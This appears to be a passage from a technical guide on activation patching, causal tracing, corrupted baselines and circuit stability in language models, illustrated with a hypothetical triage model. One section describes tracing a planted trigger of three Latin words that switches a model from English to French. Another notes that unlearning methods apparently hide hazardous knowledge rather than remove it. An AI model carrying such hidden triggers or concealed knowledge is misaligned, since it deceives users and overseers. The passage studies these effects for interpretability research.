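In 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL, the edited model scored the new, false answer above the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model scored the true answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new facts just as reliably, but the model then scored the true answer higher for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model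 stores facts.

### Does the peak predict where editing works?

That confirmation compared the average trace with the average success of edits at each layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the trace and edit success for each fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing peak was outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

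Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's recovery score at a given layer, measured over windows of five MLP layers, correlated with how well a ROME edit at that layer rewrote the fact. In GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. If editing works by overwriting what a layer stores, the correlation should be positive, because facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

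They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. These percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Most of what the choice of layer explains is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest.

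Other results in the paper are harder to explain this way. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average across these tests. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relation was strongest in a task they designed to resemble tracing, though tracing still added only about 3 points. In that task, they added noise to the subject and changed the weights until the model gave the right answer anyway.

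Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little because one edit can override information that the model builds up over many other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers predicts part of this, but not that edits also succeed at layers 1 and 25. Hase and colleagues admit that their explanation is puzzling too, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

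More broadly, they reply that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the output. This seems right, so the poor correlation doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. But the argument also weakens Meng and colleagues' case, because a successful edit no longer confirms that the model stored the fact at that layer. Similarly, if a developer finds a tracing peak for the patient's sex at layer 12 of a triage model, the peak gives her little reason to expect that changing layer 12 is the best way to remove the influence of sex.

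### The position holds up better than the layer

Later experiments have mostly supported the finding about the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats causal tracing on four models, including diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at that token, mainly in MLP blocks, although recall was more spread out in the diffusion models. Disabling MLP blocks identified the same site, which adds a test of removal to causal tracing's test of restoration.

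The layer where the effect peaks is much less stable. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing methods, reports a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. A developer who fine-tunes a model for triage therefore can't assume that a trace of the original model still applies.

Rewording the prompt can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are too few to show how common such shifts are, but if the peak marked the one place where the model stores the fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't move it.

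The wording can even determine whether the model recalls a fact at all. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model on facts in five forms, such as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", and another on the same facts only as statements. They then taught both models new facts, only as statements. The models recalled these about equally well from statements but differed sharply on the other forms. Changing the internal state just before the answer could enable or block recall of a fact the model had already learned, so the late site, which Meng and colleagues found unsurprising, does more than receive a finished answer. The tracing experiment by Meng and colleagues couldn't have detected such failures because it included only prompts that the model completed correctly.

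### Many neurons, several routes

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of the AI company Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined fact recall at the finer scale of individual MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap looked at which words and concepts each neuron's contribution promotes, as well as which inputs activate the neuron. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

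Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several routes that a person can interpret.

One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Layer 28 is far above layers 2 to 8, where *Moir* found recall concentrated in Llama-3.1-8B. The findings are compatible because a late neuron can act on information that earlier layers have already retrieved. But the early peak is not the whole mechanism, and a neuron involved in one fact can also serve others.

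This picture also conflicts less with Meng and colleagues' results than it may seem. They found MLP effects only when they restored ten layers together, which means tens of thousands of neurons. They use "localized" to mean a broad band of layers at one token position, not a small part that holds the fact by itself.

If several routes lead to the same answer, a change can block the answer without removing the fact. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

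### What a peak says about reliance

The drop in probability from 27.0% to 8.47% shows that GPT-2 XL relies on the subject's name, as expected. The peak shows that the middle-layer state at the name's last token carries enough information to restore, on average, about half of the probability lost when noise is added to the name. To claim that the model relies on that state, a researcher would also need to corrupt it in the clean run and see whether the answer changes.

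The peak also doesn't show which property of the subject matters. Noise on "Space Needle" damages everything the model could recall about it, including that it is a tower, that it is American, and that it is in Seattle. In the triage model, noise on "chest pain" would damage the body part, the severity, and even the information that the patient has a complaint. A peak at "pain" would support the claim that the state there carries something about the complaint that affects the label. It wouldn't show that the model responds to the signs of a heart attack, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know.

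A flat plot is even weaker evidence for the developer's other claim, that the model doesn't rely on the patient's sex. If Meng and colleagues had restored MLP outputs only one layer at a time, their plot would have been almost flat, and they might have concluded that MLP blocks play no part in recalling facts.

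## How does the choice of corrupted input change the result?

Meng and colleagues found their recall peak by adding random noise to the subject's name. A later comparison suggests that the peak would have been much lower if they had instead replaced "Space Needle" with the name of a building in another city. The *corrupted baseline* is the input or value that represents a feature being absent or altered. Every patching result is relative to a baseline, so "restoring this head closed 70% of the gap" means little until we know what the researcher corrupted and how.

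### What each baseline removes

Researchers mostly use five baselines. Noise and substitution change the input, while the other three overwrite a component's output directly.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Question for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random numbers to the embeddings of "chest pressure" | Does the label depend on anything those words convey? |
| Substitution | Replaces "chest pressure" with "mild headache" | Does the label depend on what differs between the two complaints? |
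| Zero | Sets a component's output to zero | Does the label depend on this output at all, including any part that never varies? |
| Average | Sets the output to its mean over a reference set of descriptions | Does the label depend on how this description differs from the set? |
| Random other input | Sets the output to its value on a randomly chosen description | Would the label change if this component were processing another patient? |

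Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so setting a component's output to zero may do more than switch it off. Suppose one attention head's output always lies between 8 and 10. Later layers may depend on it being about 9, so setting it to zero removes that constant as well as the information in the variation. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros in GPT-2 small for this reason, and also found the results noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zeros in its main experiments, but acknowledges that the value is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with averages.

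Replacing an activation with its average over a reference set removes only the information that varies across that set, so the result depends on which set is used. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always appears twice. An average over those sentences would still have carried the information that some name was repeated, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position might hold a name in one template and a verb in another. In the triage model, an average over chest pain cases would preserve whatever those cases have in common, possibly including their urgency.

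Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose a less arbitrary constant, the one that harms the model's performance least. No other constant would do less harm, so any harm that remains must come from losing information that varies between inputs. They report that using this constant identifies the components involved in fact recall better than earlier methods.

### Three corruptions of one description

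In this invented example, the clean input is "A 58-year-old man has had chest pressure for an hour", and the logit difference is 4.0 in favour of "urgent". Replacing the complaint with "mild headache" changes the logit difference to −1.0, replacing it with "slurred speech" (a possible sign of stroke) changes it to 3.8, and adding noise to the complaint's embeddings changes it to 0.5.

With "mild headache", the gap is 5.0 and the label changes. Components with high recovery scores carry something that distinguishes chest pressure from a mild headache and affects the label. This is the most direct test of the developer's claim about symptoms. However, the two complaints differ in both body part and severity, and either difference could be responsible.

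With "slurred speech", both inputs are urgent and the gap is only 0.2. A patch that moved the logit difference by 0.1 would get a recovery score of 0.5, so the score is useless here. Patching also can't detect a component that represents "possible emergency", because the two inputs share that feature. To learn how the model distinguishes a heart problem from a stroke, the researcher would need a different output, such as which specialist the model recommends. The comparison is still a useful control. If swapping one head's activation between two urgent complaints changes the label, the head's effect does not depend only on urgency.

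When the input is corrupted with noise, as in causal tracing, a high recovery score shows only that a component carries some information about the complaint. This result supports the claim that the label depends on the words "chest pressure", which is weaker than the developer's claim.

### The recall peak under noise and substitution

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of noise and substitution. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, and each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the corrupted input. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%.

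Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token produced the familiar peak around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise, but hardly any peak when it was corrupted by substitution. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under substitution, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Results were similar in GPT-2 large.

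One plausible reason is that the baselines remove different amounts of information. "Kinkakuji Temple" is also a famous building in a city, so patching a component that represents only this much restores nothing. Noise damages that information too, so restoring it may help the model. If so, both plots can be correct, because the noise plot covers everything the model recovers about the subject, while the substitution plot covers only what distinguishes Paris from Kyoto.

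Zhang and Nanda saw little effect when they restored one MLP layer at a time, under either kind of corruption, as Meng and colleagues had found with noise. They also compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Joint restoration may stop corrupted information from passing between the restored layers, or the layers may together perform a computation that none can perform alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

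### Which heads identify the indirect object?

The sentences about John and Mary, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", come from a task called *indirect object identification*. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does it mainly with three groups of attention heads:

1. *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
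2. *S-inhibition heads* (S is the subject, John) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* are the three late heads that copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Induction heads also help detect the repetition, and two *negative name-mover heads* make the answer less likely by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

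Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 such sentences by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise. They restored each head in turn and flagged those whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Head 9.9 in the table is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Output measure | Flagged with both | Only with substitution | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
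| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

Zhang and Nanda emphasise that the lists differ under every measure. But with the logit difference, which they recommend, the only difference is one extra head on the noise list. Every head flagged with either baseline belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already identified for this task. Both baselines missed most of that circuit, including two of the three name-mover heads.

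The choice of word to corrupt had a larger effect. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" intact, nearly every combination of baseline and measure identified all three name-mover heads, and none identified the S-inhibition heads. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is repeated, so patching traces that information. Changing the first two names also changes which name the model should copy, so patching identifies the heads that do the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda add the option of replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Alice", to test for components that detect whether any name repeats.

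### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model *off-distribution*, into internal states unlike any that occur in ordinary use. How its components behave may then tell us little about how the model normally works. "The Colosseum" is an ordinary phrase, but an embedding with large random numbers added doesn't correspond to any word in the training data.

They offer three pieces of evidence. The first is head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues classed as a duplicate-token head and which should help the model. Restoring it appeared to hurt the model under noise but not under substitution. On clean sentences, this head attends from the second "John" to the first, but under noise that pattern largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

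On clean sentences, the name-mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Substitution preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but under noise the heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda take this nearly even split as a sign that noise has disrupted the mechanism. This is weak evidence, because an intact mechanism should also split attention almost evenly when no name is clearly repeated and nothing else favors either one.

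The experiment on the S-inhibition heads is more convincing. If noise had only removed the signal about the repeated name, restoring that signal should have repaired the answer. Restoring these heads together repaired it under substitution, with a recovery score of 1.04, but the score reached only 0.49 under noise. The name-mover heads' attention also returned nearly to normal under substitution but not under noise. Under noise, corrupted information was apparently still reaching the name-mover heads by other routes.

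Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. One of their experiments shows that noise does not always exaggerate effects. They gave GPT-J arithmetic problems, such as adding numbers up to 250, and either replaced the two numbers with random ones or added noise to them. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak in the MLP layers up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

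On two further tasks, noise mainly made the results harder to interpret. In one, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Substituting "01" for "45" flagged five heads by the logit difference, and earlier studies had found four of them with more elaborate methods. Noise flagged eight heads, and only three of them matched those from substitution. Under noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful when Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference but helpful when they measured probability. In the other task, a small four-layer model had to fill in a variable name in Python documentation. Noise again produced a messier list, but every combination of baseline and measure flagged the same two heads, which earlier work had identified as the ones that move the name. Perhaps almost any baseline can detect the strongest components in a circuit.

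Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they only restored clean activations. They recommend substitution wherever possible, and noise only where no comparable word exists or the tokens don't line up. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), for example, traces how an analyst's written argument affects a model's numerical estimate. It adds noise to whole stretches of text, for which a matching substitute would be hard to write.

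### A test on a planted trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the warning about noise. Kulumba and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise in one version of the experiment and with common English words such as "the" and "of" in another. They ran both versions on the same 30 prompts, with five random draws each.

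With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar output instead of continuing in English in 6 of 10 test cases. The patching results were still close in most places. Recovery from restoring the final position agreed within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, and so did recovery from restoring the last MLP block.

At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words, even though the restored activation was the same. The model is still assembling the trigger in layers 4 to 7, and Kulumba and colleagues argue that the heads there could not finish assembling it when the other positions contained noise.

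They conclude that noise exaggerates the numbers but leaves the structure of the circuit unchanged. Their results don't quite support either claim. At layer 3, noise gave much lower recovery than English words did. It also left a narrower gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, although they had expected a wider one. They say the trigger forms at layers 4 to 5 under both baselines, but a recovery of 47% at layer 3 puts the halfway point earlier. The two baselines clearly agree in later layers, but in early layers, where the model is still combining words, the choice of baseline can determine whether a researcher finds anything.

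Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a patching effect includes both the patched component's own contribution and its interactions with other components, which depend on the state of those components. In a restoring experiment, the baseline sets that state for the whole network. On the indirect-object circuit, they found that components whose importance depends on others could be missed or look more important than they are.

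### Zero, average or another input

Results can differ just as much between the baselines used to overwrite activations. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven well-known studies that test circuits, the sets of components thought to carry out a behaviour, and found that no two used the same combination of methods. The usual test leaves the circuit alone, overwrites everything else, and measures how much of the logit difference remains.

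Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference when they overwrote the other heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other inputs instead, the scores were consistently lower. When they overwrote individual connections between components instead of whole components, the scores were higher, with a median well above 100%. Other combinations gave scores below zero. Scores also rose when the averages were taken over more sentences.

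To find out which baseline was right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers built from known programs. One of these models calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x", and it has a connection that carries only the position of each letter. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information and makes the program fail, so the connection appears essential. But replacing its activation with one from another input makes the connection appear irrelevant. The output doesn't change, because the third letter is in third place in every input.

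Both results are valid because, as Miller and colleagues write, "the ablation partly determines the task." An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit found by replacing activations with zeros, and all three seemed to fall short. But the methods themselves used activations from other inputs as replacements, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that matched the methods' own baseline, all three recovered it perfectly. In the triage model, replacing activations with zeros would identify the components that make the model answer with a label at all. Replacing them with an average over triage descriptions would not identify those components, but would identify the ones that choose between labels.

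Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these baselines on one scale. Suppose a component has activation $a$ on the clean input and $a'$ on a matched input with the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$, then overwriting the activation with any value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 keeps the clean activation, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the opposite activation. Suppose a triage neuron has activation 6 for chest pressure and 2 for a mild headache, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, well past the neuron's value for a mild headache. If the neuron's average over many descriptions is 3, replacing the activation with that average is a dose of −0.5. For another pair of complaints with activations of 4.2 and 3.8,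 the same average is a dose of −5.

Ahmad and colleagues measured doses like these in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged simple statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. Overwriting these neurons with an average gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude for some pairs. Overwriting them with an activation from a randomly chosen statement changed almost nothing if that statement had the same answer, and amounted to a full swap if it had the opposite answer.

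The mix of cases in the reference set therefore also affects the result. Ahmad and colleagues show that if a fraction $q$ of the set has the same answer as the clean input, the average dose is $2q - 1$. If 10% of a hospital's descriptions are urgent, overwriting a component with the overall average gives urgent cases an average dose of −0.8, almost a full swap, and non-urgent cases +0.8, almost no change. A developer could wrongly conclude that the component matters only for urgent patients, when the difference comes entirely from the mix.

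Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, at a single answer position. Between doses of −1 and +1, the later components they measured responded roughly in proportion to the dose, but below −1 the response levelled off. The scale also requires a matched pair of inputs, as a substitution experiment does.

### Noise and edits in images

Substitution is harder with images because no single token stands for "red" or "car". Many studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have therefore added noise to the whole image. The noise damages the background and every object along with the property in question.

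In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) instead edited a single object, attribute or relationship between objects. For a question such as "Is the car red?", a language model proposed a replacement colour, a second tool outlined the car, and a third repainted only that region. The researchers inspected the edited images and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or changed something else. They then patched activations between the original and edited images in two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, using 12,647 yes-or-no questions.

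Both models linked objects in the image to words in the question around layers 5 to 10, earlier than they linked attributes and relationships, around layers 9 to 15. Noise over the whole image could not separate these because it damages all three at once. This is a good reason to use edited images, but Wang, Hu and Jiang don't run the same experiment with noise, so we don't know how much the results would differ. Repainting can also leave traces that a model might detect even if a person wouldn't.

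They also kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one. This filter guarantees an effect to trace, so it suits a study of where a model processes colour. It would be a poor way to test whether a model relies on colour, because it discards every case in which the edit made no difference.

### A procedure for choosing a baseline

For a claim about a named feature, these results suggest the following steps.

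1. **Change only the claimed feature.** To test for reliance on the complaint, replace "chest pressure" with "mild headache" and leave the patient's age, sex and the duration alone. Choose substitutes with the same number of tokens, and write down everything else that the substitution changes, such as the body part.

2. **Confirm that the output moves.** Run the model on both inputs before patching anything. If the logit difference barely changes, recovery scores will be unstable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* had to cap its most extreme values because noise hardly affected the answer in some conditions. For the claim that the model does not rely on the patient's sex, a small change is what the developer expects, so she should keep those pairs and report the raw change in logit difference.

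3. **Keep the corrupted input natural.** A clinician should be able to read it as an ordinary description. Reading what the model writes in response is a cheap further check, and it is how Kulumba and colleagues discovered the debris that noise produced. If no natural substitute exists, use noise and disclose it.

4. **Use several baselines.** For the triage model, these could be several mild complaints, a second urgent complaint, and an average over a stated set of descriptions with a stated share of urgent cases. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, combines an average over the dataset, an average over altered versions of each formula, and a single close substitute. It leaves out zeros and noise because they push the model off-distribution.

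5. **Report disagreement.** *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value and the reference set implicit, which makes conflicting results impossible to interpret. Suppose overwriting a head with its activation for "mild headache" lowers the logit difference by 3.0, and overwriting it with its activation for "slurred speech" lowers it by 0.1. The head then probably carries something about urgency. If both lower it by 3.0, the head distinguishes chest pressure from other complaints, urgent or not, and the developer should narrow her claim accordingly.

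## How many runs and examples does a reliable result need?

Once a researcher has chosen a baseline, each patched run gives her one number for one patient description. Restoring the layer 15 head might close 70% of the gap for a 58-year-old man with chest pressure but only 30% for a 40-year-old woman with the same complaint. She can average over many runs, but a patching experiment has several things to average over, and the resulting averages support different claims.

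| What varies | Example from triage | What averaging over it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise draws | Ten sets of random numbers added to "chest pressure" | The effect of noise on this one description |
| Prompts | Other patients with chest pressure | The effect across patients like these |
| Paraphrases | "58M, chest pressure x 1h" | The effect across ways of writing the same case |
| Substituted words | "Mild headache", "runny nose", "sore toe" | The effect across mild complaints, not just one |
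| Training seeds | The same model trained again from different random weights | The effect of the training method, not of one copy of the model |

A hospital that buys one model can ignore variation between training seeds, since the developer's claim is about that model. A claim that "models trained this way rely on symptoms" needs to be tested on several copies trained with different seeds.

### More prompts or more noise draws?

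Suppose a researcher uses $n$ prompts with $m$ noise draws each. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the effect between prompts and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between noise draws on the same prompt. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Its square root is the standard error, and the mean usually falls within two standard errors of the true average. With both deviations at 0.5, the formula gives:

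| Prompts | Noise draws per prompt | Patched runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.05 |

Using ten times as many prompts cuts the standard error by two thirds, while spending the same number of patched runs on extra noise draws barely reduces it. Extra draws shrink only the second term, so with 20 prompts the standard error cannot fall below 0.11. Extra draws are useful when prompts are scarce or when the researcher wants a reliable result for an individual prompt.

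The formula assumes independent prompts, but 200 descriptions written from five sentence templates are not independent. If the average effect differs between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, this adds 0.3²/5 to the variance and raises the standard error from 0.05 to 0.14. Adding more patients to the same five templates hardly reduces the standard error.

### What an average hides

A precise average can still describe the model badly. If a component has an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean effect is 0.4, which is wrong for every prompt. If another component has an effect of +0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the rest, its mean effect is 0. With 200 prompts, the standard error of that mean would be only about 0.04, so a researcher would report with some confidence that the component has no effect.

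Cancellation is a particular danger for the claim about the patient's sex. If a head raises the urgency of men's chest pain and lowers the urgency of men's abdominal pain, its average effect could be close to zero. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would reveal the cancellation, but it would also count random fluctuation as an effect, so the researcher again needs a harmless edit for comparison. Plotting all the individual effects is easier and shows both problems at once.

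Mixtures like these occur in real models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence of the John and Mary type. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two distinct clusters depending on the order of the names, so an average over both orders blends the two. Effects can also reverse between sentences. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a circuit identified on one sentence as making a plural verb more likely. Patching the same circuit in another sentence made a singular verb more likely.

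### Recovery scores when the gap is small

Recovery scores are awkward to average because each one is a ratio. Here are three invented pairs of descriptions:

| Gap between clean and corrupted outputs | Change produced by the patch | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The mean score is 1.8, almost entirely because of the pair on which the patch changed the logit difference least. Dividing the total change (6.7) by the total gap (9.1) gives a more sensible 0.74. Meng and colleagues' figure of 47% for the recall peak is likewise a ratio of averages. Dividing the totals gives more weight to pairs with large gaps, so a researcher who cares about borderline patients should also report the raw changes in logit difference.

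Wu and colleagues found that a single sentence can produce an extreme ratio. They ran each circuit with the rest of the model corrupted, divided the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output, and measured how far the result was from 1. For GPT-2 small on one subject–verb agreement template, the distance was small for most sentences but about 20 for one. For that sentence, the distance was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but reached about 80 with a larger circuit, which should have been at least as good.

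The extreme values came from sentences on which the full model hardly responded to the change of input. The distance between circuit and model, measured without the division, tended to be smaller on these sentences, so Wu and colleagues regard the extreme scores as largely harmless. Their analysis also suggests that the division only partly explains these scores. When the model responds weakly, its most important connections lose more of their contribution than its minor ones, so a circuit of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the response.

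### How stable are circuits?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined how much patching results change when the data or settings change. The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one instruction-tuned. The three tasks were the sentences about John and Mary, subject–verb agreement, and completing a war's dates with a later year.

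One study measured exact effects by patching each connection in GPT-2 small separately on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect. The study then estimated the same effects from gradients, as attribution patching does, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is a "volatile random variable" and not a fixed property, which is fair for a single input. Averaging over many prompts gives a much more reliable estimate. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean, or to 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean.

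Circuits are less stable than averages because the method scores every connection and keeps only those above a cutoff. If two connections have nearly equal scores on either side of the cutoff, a small change in the data can switch which one is included.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used *bootstrap resampling*. From a dataset of 1,000 prompts, for example, a researcher draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. She then repeats the whole analysis on the new dataset. Méloux and colleagues repeated both steps 100 times. The variation between the results estimates how much the results depend on which prompts were in the original dataset.

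They compared the resulting circuits by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 connections share 15, they have 25 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Méloux and colleagues also generated new datasets for each task and paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject–verb agreement. The table therefore includes averages without that task, calculated from their results for each model. They measured each circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differed from the full model's.

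| Source of variation | Mean overlap | Overlap without agreement task | Mean error | Error without agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 44% | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 30% | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the particular connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change. But it is strange that resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating a new one, since a new dataset is also a random sample. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the average error was 66% under resampling and 15% on new datasets. Such a large difference suggests that the original dataset differed systematically from the generated ones, so comparing the rows may not separate the effect of sampling from that of rewording.

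Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama on the task with years, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were 20% and 19%. Several explanations can evidently fit the same behaviour about equally well. On the names task, two other circuits shared a single connection and both had an error of 69%. That result is less interesting, because circuits that usually give different answers from the model don't explain its behaviour.

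Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits for the task with years in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once, and a few connections still recurred in most of them. Of 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. Any one circuit would therefore include many connections that most of the others lacked, but it would probably also include many of these seven.

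The strength of the noise mattered too. Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The relative variation in overlap peaked near 0.2, so a circuit found at one strength may not appear at another. They recommend trying a range of strengths and reporting how the circuit changes.

### A bar for stability

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum mean overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They list bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes. Its score is 1.00, but most settings gave a circuit with a single connection for this combination, so the resampled circuits had little room to differ.

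The threshold is also strict for small circuits. Two circuits of seven connections that differ in one connection overlap by 6/8, or 0.75, and so fail. But even low overlaps are far above chance. Two random sets of 20 connections from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 0.01 connections on average. Overlap also counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core of connections.

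Their evidence comes from small models and three tasks with clear rules. They measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, on two of the tasks, and built all their circuits from gradient estimates. They argue that any method that averages scores and applies a cutoff will have similar problems. This is plausible, but better scores might reduce them.

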